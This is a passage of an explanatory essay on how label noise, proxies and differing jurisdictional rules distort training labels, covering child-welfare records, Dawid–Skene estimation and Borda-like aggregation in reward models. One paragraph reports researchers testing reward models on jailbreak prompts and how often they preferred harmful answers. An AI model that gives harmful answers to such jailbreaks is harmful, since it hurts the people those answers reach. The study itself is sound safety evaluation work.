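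Guerdan and colleagues recommend several checks on measurement. Developers can train on one proxy and test against others, as the AFST team did with hospital injuries. They can calculate how much measurement error it would take to overturn their conclusions. They can also apply the "Oracle Test" by considering what concerns would remain if a model predicted the proxy perfectly. A perfect forecast of removals in Allegheny County would still give low scores to children who were at risk but could safely stay at home with support.

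Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with AI predictions. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the proxy as identical to the outcome of interest, assumed that the person and the model had the same information, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes.

### Officials' decisions as labels

If outcomes are such poor proxies, perhaps a model should learn from officials' decisions instead. A call worker is legally responsible for the decision, hears the caller, and knows that an investigation burdens a family. The worker also answers to supervisors, and courts can review what the agency does next. On this view, past decisions by accountable officials may be the most legitimate labels available. They are also closer than a list of facts to the direct judgements in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment.

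*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence for this view. It uses 46,544 Allegheny referrals to compare a model trained on placements with one trained on call workers' decisions. The model trained on call workers' decisions was better at finding cases in which investigators later substantiated the allegation or offered services, but the placement model was much better at predicting placements. Call workers were therefore responding to risks that the placement label missed, but a model that copied their decisions would lose some of the information in that label.

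The researchers also combined the two labels, using call workers' decisions where the workers seemed to agree and placements elsewhere. Only one worker had decided each referral, so they estimated agreement indirectly, by looking for decisions that a model could predict with at least 95 percent confidence without relying heavily on any one worker's past choices. The combined model was better than the placement model at finding substantiated cases and families offered services, and about as good at predicting placements.

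This approach assumes that officials who agree are right. In a simulation based on emergency-room data, the combined model did slightly better than one trained only on outcomes, with an AUC of 0.82 against 0.80, even when half of the simulated experts turned away every woman. When all of them did, its AUC fell to 0.60 because it learned their shared bias. A local recording rule can also produce agreement. Call workers in one county may agree because they follow the same instructions, even if a neighbouring county's instructions would lead to the opposite decision.

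Even when officials are accountable for their decisions, a recorded decision may not be a considered judgement. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that officials give reasons for many administrative decisions only if someone challenges them. The Danish caseworker who left a man in the "ready to work" category was following the rules on documents but doubted the result, and a training file would include the category without the caseworker's doubt.

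Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting new judgements for the specific decision a model will support, under conditions designed to limit bias. This costs more than reusing old files, and someone must decide whom to ask, since judgements may vary between groups and places. The officials who made past decisions had a legal mandate to do so, but only within their jurisdiction. A Danish caseworker's decision about whether a claimant is ready to work, for example, has no legal authority over a claimant in Sweden.

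## When a different rule is treated as an error

A developer who pools two offices' files might well use standard machine learning methods for cleaning up conflicting labels. Most of these methods assume that each case has one true label. When two offices label a case differently, such a method treats at least one of the labels as an error, even if each office followed its own rule correctly.

### A true label, a recorded label and a matrix

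Label noise is the departure of recorded labels from an assumed true label. The usual model describes it with a transition matrix, T, which gives the chance that a case with each true label will receive each recorded label. Suppose clerks at one office sometimes type the wrong code:

| True label | Recorded as neglect | Recorded as not neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Not neglect | 0.05 | 0.95 |

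If 80 percent of the cases with certain inputs are truly neglect, the files will record neglect in 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 73 percent of them. Anyone who knows the matrix can reverse the calculation: (0.73 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.80.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) builds this calculation into training in two ways. In "forward" correction, the model predicts the true label, the matrix converts this into a prediction of the recorded label, and training compares the result with the recorded label. A model that predicts 0.80 for these cases then matches the recorded 0.73. "Backward" correction leaves the prediction unchanged and uses the inverse of the matrix to adjust the penalty, so that on average it equals the penalty true labels would have given. In experiments with artificially corrupted labels, forward correction did better,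 and estimating the matrix was the weak point.

Patrini and colleagues estimated the label-noise transition matrix from "perfect examples", cases that certainly belong to one class. If a case is certainly neglect, any other recorded label must be a mistake, so the labels on such cases show the error rates. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, point out that with this method a poor estimate for a single case can distort the whole matrix. They instead select a group of cases that very probably belong to a class and count the labels in that group.

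Both methods assume class-dependent noise, in which the chance of an error depends only on the true label. With instance-dependent noise, that chance also depends on the individual case. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which doctors mislabel more often than a clear one. De Juan and colleagues say the class-dependent assumption has worked in practice even where noise may vary between cases.

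It would not work for a difference in rules. In the earlier two-office example, the offices disagreed only about severity-3 cases. A method that looks for perfect examples would pick cases of severity 1 and 5, find no errors, and produce a matrix that changes nothing. The model would still give severity-3 cases a score of 0.8.

### Estimating each labeller's errors

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to use disagreements among people who labeled the same cases to estimate each person's error rates, even when nobody knows the true answers. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, report that Dawid and Skene's data came from five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

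The method begins with a guess at each true label, often the majority's answer. It compares each labeller with the guesses to get that labeller's error rates, then uses the error rates to revise the guesses, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out the revision step, which in slightly simplified notation is:

P(yᵢ = k | labels) ∝ πₖ × Πₘ θₘ(zᵢₘ | k)

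Here πₖ is the share of all cases in class k, and θₘ(zᵢₘ | k) is how often labeller m gives the label zᵢₘ to cases that truly belong to class k. Multiplying these terms assumes that the labellers err independently of one another among cases with the same true label.

Dawid and Skene's method does well when a correct answer exists. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve people coding products: five experts, five mediocre coders, and two who were wrong more often than right. With three labels per product, the method scored 0.882 and majority voting scored 0.812. When errors also depended on the true class, the gap widened, with scores of 0.881 and 0.794. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set for models that process video and sound, uses the method so that "systematically unreliable annotators are automatically down-weighted". An office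 that consistently applies an unusual rule would look like one of those annotators.

### Three offices and one hundred cases

Suppose three offices each code the same 100 reports without typing errors. Of these reports, 40 are severe, 20 middling and 40 mild. All three offices record the severe cases as neglect and the mild ones as not neglect. Offices A and B also record the middling cases as neglect, while office C does not.

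Most of the offices call 60 cases neglect, so Dawid and Skene's method starts by treating those 60 as the true cases. Offices A and B recorded exactly those 60. Office C recorded only 40 of them, so its estimated sensitivity (the share of true cases it records) is 0.67. Further rounds change nothing, because these estimates already reproduce the data exactly.

Now suppose office B had used the narrow rule too. The majority would then have recorded only 40 cases as neglect, and office C would have no errors. Office A would have recorded neglect in 20 of the 60 cases that count as not neglect, so its specificity (the share of such cases that it correctly leaves out) would be 0.67.

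| | Two offices use the broad rule | Two offices use the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cases treated as true neglect | 60 | 40 |
| Office A (broad) | No errors | Specificity 0.67 |
| Office B | No errors (broad) | No errors (narrow) |
| Office C (narrow) | Sensitivity 0.67 | No errors |

The families and the labels from offices A and C are the same in both versions. Only office B's rule differs, but with that change none of office C's labels are counted as errors any more, and some of office A's are.

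Starting from a different guess would not solve the problem. Suppose someone assumes, in the first version, that the narrow rule is true. Offices A and B would then each be wrong about a third of the 60 cases that are not neglect. If their errors were independent, the two offices should disagree on about 27 cases, but they never do. The broad rule therefore fits the data better under the model's assumptions. Offices that follow the same written instructions will always agree in this way, and the method counts their agreement as evidence that they are right.

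The error rate is also useless for correcting office C's files. The correction would be to divide the share of cases that office C records as neglect by 0.67. For severe cases, that gives 1 / 0.67 = 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. For middling cases, the share stays at 0. The figure of 0.67 averages complete agreement on severe cases with complete disagreement on middling ones, so it describes neither group.

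Walter and Irwig found the same ambiguity in real data. Three experienced radiologists read chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickened lung linings. Readers 1 and 3 found thickening in 88 and 85 men, and reader 2 in 116. Under the model, reader 2's estimated false-positive rate was 3.5 percent, compared with about 1 percent for the others. Walter and Irwig concluded that reader 2 was either less accurate or using different diagnostic strategies, despite attempts to standardise the readings. They added that readers 1 and 3 might share the same errors. Reader 2 also missed 19 men whom both others flagged, more than either other reader missed in this way, so a lower threshold alone does not fully explain the difference.

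Some extensions of the method also estimate how difficult each case is. They would probably rate the middling cases as difficult because the offices disagree about them, even though each office can easily code them under its own rule. Other extensions allow for subgroups of labellers, but these still assume one true class for each item, as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes.

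### Cases that only one office has coded

The three-office example is more favorable than most administrative data, because jurisdictions seldom code each other's cases. Maine's investigators, for example, do not rule on New Jersey's reports.

Without that overlap, the error rates cannot be estimated from the files. Each office has at least three unknowns (the true rate of neglect, the false positive rate and the false negative rate) but supplies only one number, the share of cases it records as neglect. Two offices that code only their own cases therefore supply two numbers for six unknowns. For observers who code the same cases, Walter and Irwig counted three numbers for five unknowns with two observers, and seven for seven with three, so three observers is the minimum without further assumptions. *InstanT* (2023) restates a proof that, when error rates vary from case to case, two independent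 labels per case are too few and three are enough.

Two labellers can be enough under stronger assumptions. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, divide cases into two groups by a model's score. The six numbers from the two groups determine all six unknowns if the true rate differs between the groups, each labeller's error rates are the same in both, and the labellers err independently. Both labellers must also label cases in both groups, so the method still needs overlap.

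A developer can always replace the missing overlap with an assumption, but that assumption may decide the question at issue. For example, Maine records a high rate of child victims and New Jersey a low one. A developer who assumes that children in the two states are equally safe will attribute the whole difference to recording, while one who assumes that the states record victims the same way will attribute it all to safety.

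### How recent research handles differences between sources

In sleep medicine, differences in practice are easily treated as "noise". Experts divide a night's recording into stages of sleep, and *LLM-Assisted Label Noise Correction for EEG-Based Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) cites studies in which they agreed on 72 to 82 percent of labels. It describes the rest as systematic label noise and aims to correct it. *Towards Multi-Source Domain Generalization for Sleep Staging with Noisy Labels* (2026) recognises that disagreement varies between datasets, scorers and clinical protocols, but its benchmark simulates the problem by replacing 20, 40 or 60 percent of labels with a random wrong stage, or by mixing up particular stages at set rates. A model could perform well despite these simulated errors and still fail on data from a clinic that uses another protocol.

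Work on instance-dependent noise comes closer, but it usually attributes errors to difficulty. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) creates such noise by degrading inputs by varying amounts. This is a reasonable model of a blurry scan, but a neglect report of middling severity can be clear, and improving the file would not make offices with different rules agree.

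*GreenRFM* (2026), a study of models that learn from medical scans and reports, has a design much more like the three-office example. The experiment takes between 20 and 100 percent of the training labels marked "uncertain" and turns them into negatives, into positives, or into a random mixture. Separately, it flips confirmed labels at random. A recording rule also sends every uncertain case to the same side. But the experiment evaluates all the models on one set of clean labels, so it measures how much departing from one convention lowers a model's score and cannot compare two conventions on equal terms.

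*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) is unusually explicit in separating variation between observers from label noise. It calls them "related but not identical" and says that its method addresses only noise. On a medical image dataset, the method's score for detecting wrong labels stayed around 80 percent even when 60 to 80 percent of labels were wrong. The researchers had added the wrong labels themselves, so they knew which ones the method should find.

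Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a useful framework from survey statistics that divides labeling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. An office's recording rule would appear as a stable tendency. The framework also allows each annotator to have their own true label, and it includes a diagnostic for whether a task behaves as if it has one shared truth or several. Chew and colleagues tested the framework on a dataset in which several people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found evidence for each kind of variation proposed. Applying it to offices would again require the offices to label the same cases.

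### Where the noise model fits

Many errors in administrative data are simple mistakes. A clerk types 310 instead of 320, or a data warehouse attaches a hospital visit to the wrong child because two children share a name and a date of birth. The office would correct the mistake if someone showed it the file, as Maryland corrected its count of child deaths.

Random errors of this sort do limited damage if they are rare enough. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that if every label has the same chance of being flipped, and that chance is below one half, the expected ranking of models by accuracy stays the same. If clerks flip 10 percent of labels, a model that is truly wrong 5 percent of the time will appear wrong 14 percent of the time, and one truly wrong 20 percent of the time will appear wrong 26 percent. But when the data mixes two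 recording rules, the ranking depends on which office supplied more of the data.

Coders' errors must also plausibly be independent in the required sense. According to *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), this holds if the errors come from pure mistakes or inattention. It fails if coders apply a different definition from the researchers', for example by calling a speech pro-immigration only when the speaker both values immigrants and wants looser rules. Clear coding instructions help because most of the remaining errors are then slips.

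This suggests using noise methods within each office and treating the label that office's rule requires as the true one. Experienced staff could recode a sample of files, and the developer could estimate a separate noise matrix for each office. Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that the senior person is always right, because that person's mistakes would then be counted as other people's errors. Using several recoders would therefore be safer than relying on one.

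A developer who wants to convert one office's labels into another's can also estimate a matrix between the two rules, without treating either set of labels as the correct one. The conversion should depend on details such as severity, because a single average rate would fail, as it did for office C.

### Tests that separate an error from a convention

The most direct test is to recode the same files under each office's rulebook. If office C's label matches its own rulebook but not office A's, the difference comes from the rule. If the label matches neither rulebook, it is probably a mistake. Brå ran this kind of test on totals when it recalculated Swedish rape figures under German rules.

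*Disparities in Social Determinants among Performances of Mortality Prediction with Machine Learning* (2021) applied six definitions of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, to the same hospital data. The share of patients counted as septic differed significantly, and the Sepsis-3 definition was the strictest. *MGP-AttTCN* (2019) compared two ways of dating the start of sepsis. If a patient's liver failed before a general collapse, one method dated sepsis to the liver failure and the other to the collapse. Models performed differently on the two sets of labels, although the patients and their measurements were the same. These models are old, but the labels would differ in the same way for a newer one.

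Recoding works only if the file contains the facts needed to apply both rules. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) points out that some definitions of sepsis depend on a blood culture, so a patient who never had one is negative by definition. The label follows the rule, but the patient might count as septic under another hospital's rule, and nobody can now run the missing test. Checking how accurately a developer extracted the labels does not help either. Rosen and Culotta's check of their court labels, for example, could not show whether another court would have recorded the same hearings differently.

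Researchers can avoid the problem of missing facts by writing short descriptions of cases, called vignettes, and asking staff from both offices to code them. If staff within each office agree but the offices differ, the likely cause is a difference in rules or training. If staff within the same office disagree, the rule may be vague or people may be applying it carelessly. Having each person code some vignettes twice would help separate these two causes, because careless mistakes should not recur on the same cases.

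Disagreement alone does not show that people are using different definitions. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) reports that sepsis experts from across the United States often failed to agree when they reviewed the same patient cases. They could have been using different definitions, reading the evidence differently, or both. A vignette study of sepsis would need to ask the experts which definition they were using. Staff may also answer vignettes more readily than they would make a real finding against a parent, as the earlier experiment on factual and normative labels suggests.

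Agencies can also create overlap in their ordinary work. If an agency rotated health inspectors at random, for example, it could estimate how strict each one was. Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Ads*, cite evidence that two inspectors can give the same restaurant drastically different scores. They warn that an algorithm trained on such scores may send more inspections to places where inspectors are strictest, and they criticise research on noisy labels for generally ignoring the structure of the noise. A lasting difference between inspectors who share a rulebook would point to inconsistent application, while the same difference between inspectors from two cities might just reflect different food codes.

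If nobody can recode the files or question staff, the remaining evidence comes from comparing labels across dates and borders. Henderson and colleagues note that developers can learn in advance from a change in the law that the data will shift. A new convention should change the labels abruptly on the day it takes effect, mainly for the cases it covers, and often with an opposite change in a neighbouring category, as in Sweden in 2005. Careless mistakes are unlikely to start or stop on that date, although a badly designed new form could introduce an error on the same day as a new rule.

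Researchers could compare similar families on either side of a county line. If recorded neglect jumps at the line without a similar jump in injuries treated in hospital, that would suggest the counties record neglect differently. But the counties may also differ in their schools, police and services, which could affect both what happens to children and who reports it. The comparison is therefore more convincing if the jump appears or disappears when one county changes its rule.

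## When disagreement is pooled into one set of preferences

Offices seldom code each other's cases, but developers who collect human feedback often have several people label the same item. Researchers therefore know far more about disagreement among raters than about disagreement among offices. Many no longer assume, as most work on label noise does, that only one of the conflicting labels can be true.

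### From noise to information

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between people's labels. These differences come from ambiguous items, honest disagreements and questions with several right answers, but not from slips of attention. Assuming one true label makes sense when the question is whether a picture contains a bird, but much less sense when it is whether a comment is toxic. Plank sorts training methods into two groups. The first resolves the variation by majority vote, by dropping contested items, or by estimating each labeller's errors, as Dawid and Skene did. The second trains on the separate labels, for instance by giving the model the share of people who chose each label.

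Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) apply the idea to post-training, the stage in which developers tune a language model on human feedback. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, their position paper, describes how researchers first treated variation among annotators as noise and later as a signal that could improve a model. They argue that it should now count as a *Selbstzweck*, something to preserve for its own sake, because it embodies the plurality of human values. Yet they report that most major public preference datasets have one annotator per item or merge several annotators' choices into one.

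Whether variation deserves that status depends partly on what people disagree about. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which three to five people had judged the same pair of chatbot answers. They disagreed on 39 percent of the pairs in the first dataset and 24 percent in the second. In a hand-coded sample of these disagreements, differing preferences about length contributed to 38 percent in the first dataset and 44 percent in the second. Refusals on safety grounds contributed to 16 percent in the first and none in the second. Most of the disagreement was real, but much of it concerned style.

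Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during tuning. In one model trained on merged labels, the higher-scoring answer led by an average of 1.57 points where people agreed and by nearly as much, 1.22 points, where they disagreed. Training on each person's label separately did not fix this.

### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that developers should decide in advance what they want from annotators. Under the descriptive paradigm, annotators give their own views, as in a survey. Under the prescriptive paradigm, they apply one belief set out in the developer's guidelines. Neither paradigm is better in general, but a dataset that aims at neither has no clear use, because it captures neither the range of beliefs nor a consistent rule.

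They tested the difference by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

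Giving people the short definition produced no more agreement than asking for their opinions, and the two groups disagreed about much the same posts. People with little guidance evidently relied on their own views. Something similar could happen with Pennsylvania's report form, which does not define "adequately."

Official records are mostly meant to be prescriptive, since each office wants its staff to apply its rule. But a developer who pools files from several offices gets a dataset with no single rule. The dataset isn't a survey of officials' beliefs either, because they weren't giving their opinions.

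### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when preference data combine people who judge by different standards. They define hidden context as anything that affects people's choices but is not among the model's inputs, such as the rater's identity, the date or the instructions. Jurisdiction is hidden context if raters from several states compare answers about child neglect and the training data omit each rater's state.

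Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score u and assumes that people choose a over b with probability

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, the best fit satisfies this condition for every option a:

Σ_c σ(u(a) − u(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c)

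Here c runs over the other options, p(a, c) is the share of people who choose a over c, and σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The left side is how often the model predicts that option a will win, and the right side is how often it actually wins. Raising a's score raises its predicted wins, so an option that wins more often must have a higher score.

The learned order therefore matches that of the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give any option any score. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) confirms the result for standard training on human feedback when no constraint keeps the tuned model close to its original behaviour.

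Suppose raters from two states compare three responses to a report that a hungry seven-year-old is home alone: (a) only offer the family help, (b) investigate, or (c) ask a court to remove the child. State A's raters, who make up 60 percent of the total, prefer (a), then (b), then (c). State B's raters, the other 40 percent, prefer (b), then (c), then (a).

| Response | Chosen over a | Chosen over b | Chosen over c | Average |
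|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: offer help | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b: investigate | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| c: seek removal | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

Investigating wins, although 60 percent of raters put help first. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores predict that about 58 percent of raters would choose investigating over help, but only 40 percent do. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same structure, in which five people rank colours and red wins although three of them put blue first.

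If the developer leaves removal out of the options, help wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Removal was nobody's first choice, but including it changes which state's first choice the model learns. State A must supply more than two thirds of the raters for its first choice to win with all three options, but only just over half with two.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If State A's raters falsely ranked removal above investigating, the scores would be 0.6 for help, 0.5 for removal and 0.4 for investigating, and help, their real first choice, would win.

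### The choice of comparisons

Developers rarely compare every pair equally often. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that tunes the language model without a separate reward model. It shows that the learned order depends on how often each kind of answer appears in the comparisons, even with unlimited data. In one example, raising one answer's share from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two.

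The neglect example behaves the same way. If the developer draws both answers in each pair at random from one pool, investigating wins only when removal makes up more than a fifth of the pool. A language model often writes the candidate answers. The tuned model learns State A's first choice if that model seldom suggests removal, and State B's if it often does. The developer may not realize that this is a choice between two states' practices.

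Shirali and colleagues also tested this on a Pew survey question that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. They treated the four possible replies as options and political leaning as the hidden context. The Borda count put the second-least enthusiastic reply first, although each political group ranked it only second or third. Modestly changing how often each reply served as the alternative changed the winner. Because they estimated the strength of each group's preferences from a standard choice model, the example shows that realistic opinions can produce the effect, but not how often it occurs in real training runs.

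### What comparisons leave out

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less. That saves most users a little reading, but the others may lose their chance of affording a degree.

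Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average benefit from anonymous comparisons. They also prove that the learned order matches the order of average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Careless mistakes may meet that condition, but a difference between two states' rules does not, because it moves particular options up or down.

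Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the reward model as fitting a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. They calculate how far real users' average satisfaction can fall below the best achievable level. No method can avoid some loss when each person supplies one comparison. Standard training can do much worse than the best method, especially under the usual requirement that the tuned model stay close to the original. These are worst-case results, so they do not measure how much users of an actual chatbot lose.

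A different training objective could give a different winner. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweighting the Bradley–Terry objective can make the learned order respect majority preferences. State A's first choice would then win in the neglect example, but this replaces one voting rule with another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) argues that training objectives already act as rules for collective decisions, often without anyone examining them as such.

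A developer could also separate the groups, but the comparisons may not contain enough information to do so. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between pairs cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Jurisdiction is easier to handle than most hidden context because the developer often knows where each record came from and only has to keep that information.

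### Experiments on combining labels

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues ran the experiment most like pooling two offices' files. They used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

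The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 52.4 percent of these prompts, compared with 3.7 percent for the model trained on harmlessness. The figure for the combined model, which had no information about the instruction behind each comparison, was 25.1 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Penalising answers with a wide range reduced the figure to 13.4 percent but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points. The ranges could also warn that the data was mixed, because the answers explained much less of the variation in scores when the model was trained on mixed data.

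In later experiments, people followed the same instructions but disagreed. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. They tuned seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways, and measured how toxicity changed from the untuned models.

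| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only items with full consensus | −0.039 |

Some of these differences are probably due to the amount of data. People disagreed on 85 percent of the answers, so requiring full consensus left few to train on. But averaging did much better than keeping one person's rating, even though both leave one label per answer, so the other ratings contained useful information.

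The results are weaker evidence that preserving disagreement itself helps, because averaging, which also merges everyone into a single set of preferences, did about as well as keeping every rating. A majority vote may have done worse because it discards how strongly people felt, or because three people using a five-point scale often produce no majority. The study also measured toxicity, as scored by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, and a less toxic model does not necessarily represent its raters better. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only two Western countries and underrepresented conservatives, gender minorities and older adults. The significant differences they report are by gender, age, politics and ethnicity, not country, so the study offers little direct evidence about jurisdiction.

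Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined where annotators disagree in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts that three crowdworkers each labeled as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators split only between "hateful" and "offensive" on 42.6 percent of the test posts with any disagreement. An even spread across the three possible pairs of labels would put about a third there, so disagreement is moderately concentrated in this pair.

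Muhumuza and colleagues found signs that the annotators were applying different thresholds rather than misreading posts. Annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 73 percent of the pairs who disagreed about a post on this boundary, the two highlights overlapped substantially. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels, much as two offices can read the same file and record it differently.

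A model trained on majority labels correctly labeled 80 percent of the unanimous posts and 58 percent of the contested ones. Training instead on the share of votes for each label made almost no difference. Giving the model a separate output for each annotator and averaging the outputs lowered accuracy on contested posts to 54.5 percent, though it assigned lower confidence to its mistakes. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers have to fix the problem when they collect the labels, for example by using a graduated scale of harm.

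That conclusion goes further than the accuracy figures justify. If annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen member of the panel matches the majority only 67 percent of the time, so a model can hardly be expected to reach 80 percent. Scoring against the majority label, which Plank had criticised, also gives no credit to a model that correctly predicts a split. Muhumuza and colleagues caution that their three annotators per post are too few to separate different thresholds from noise. They had no information about the annotators' backgrounds, used only one dataset and one older language model, BERT, and did not test reward models.

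Sometimes people agree that more than one answer is acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge answers to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three answers, which three of the participants judged. For 79 percent of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so picking one winner would discard an answer that most people accepted. They attribute this to coexisting cultural and historical frames. But participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, and at that rate about 81 percent of prompts would show the same pattern even if every acceptance were independent of the rest.

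Their example of Malaysia's year of independence involves jurisdiction more directly. The year can be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A reward model that learns only "1957" applies the history of one part of the country to all of it.

### How far officials resemble raters

An official applies a binding rule, while a rater often gives an opinion, so what counts as a mistake differs. A rater who sincerely finds a post hateful has labeled it correctly if the question was what the rater feels. A caseworker may sincerely believe that leaving a child alone for two hours is neglect, but recording it as neglect is an error if the state's definition excludes it. Legitimate variation within one office therefore exists mainly where the rule leaves room for judgement, whereas two offices with different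 rules can label the same case differently and both be correct.

Findings about raters' backgrounds carry over least well to administrative data. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Features of the prompts explained about 27 percent of the variation in ratings, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits, taken alone, explained about 2 percent. Living in Texas would probably have little bearing on how someone rates a prompt, but a caseworker in Texas must apply that state's definition of neglect. Jurisdiction should therefore explain more of the variation in official labels than in opinions, although Li and colleagues did not study officials.

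The contrast is weaker where the law is vague. Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation. When a decision depends on whether harm was "serious", an official's own views may influence the record much as a rater's views influence a rating.

The remedies are also harder to apply to administrative data. Ali and colleagues had about three ratings per answer, but a child welfare file usually contains one decision, so there is nothing to average. Keeping only cases with full consensus can be adapted to these files by training only on the kinds of case that every office labels alike. In the earlier two-office example, that would remove the severity-3 reports, the only ones where the choice of rule matters.

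For official records, keeping the jurisdiction with each record is the nearest equivalent to keeping every annotator's rating. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) train models to predict probabilities that match the actual frequencies within each group of annotations. They form the groups using annotators' written reasons, lists of values, or traits such as location. A developer could group official records by office without having to infer anyone's values.

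The Borda theorem applies only to comparisons. Most administrative labels are decisions about one case at a time, and the model averages the offices' labels for those, as in the earlier result. The theorem is relevant when officials from several places rank cases by urgency or choose between a chatbot's draft answers.

If 60 percent of users prefer short answers, that is some reason to make short answers the default. But if State A supplies 60 percent of the records, its law still does not apply in State B, and a compromise between the two states' definitions of neglect would have no legal force in either.

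### When there has to be one answer

Even so, many decisions require a single answer. A county must decide whether to send an investigator to a family, and a social media company must decide whether to remove a post. Röttger and colleagues argue that the company needs labels that follow its own policy for this, not a survey of opinions. Shirali and colleagues defend using a single set of preferences when a system cannot tell which group a user belongs to, or when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

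The Borda count can also be a reasonable way to reach one answer. In the neglect example, investigating is everyone's first or second choice, while offering only help is the last choice of 40 percent. Two states writing a joint protocol might well settle on investigating. The Borda count also gives less weight to extreme preferences. This hurts the students who need Pell Grants, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

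The two states would at least know they had compromised. They could publish the protocol, and either could withdraw from it. A model trained on their raters' pooled choices could reach the same answer because of how many raters each state supplied and how often removal appeared among the drafts. Xu and colleagues suggest learning from courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote but formally record dissenting opinions so that later judges can return to them. A single learned score for "investigate" contains no record of the dissent or which state it came from.

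## Which country's rules language models assume

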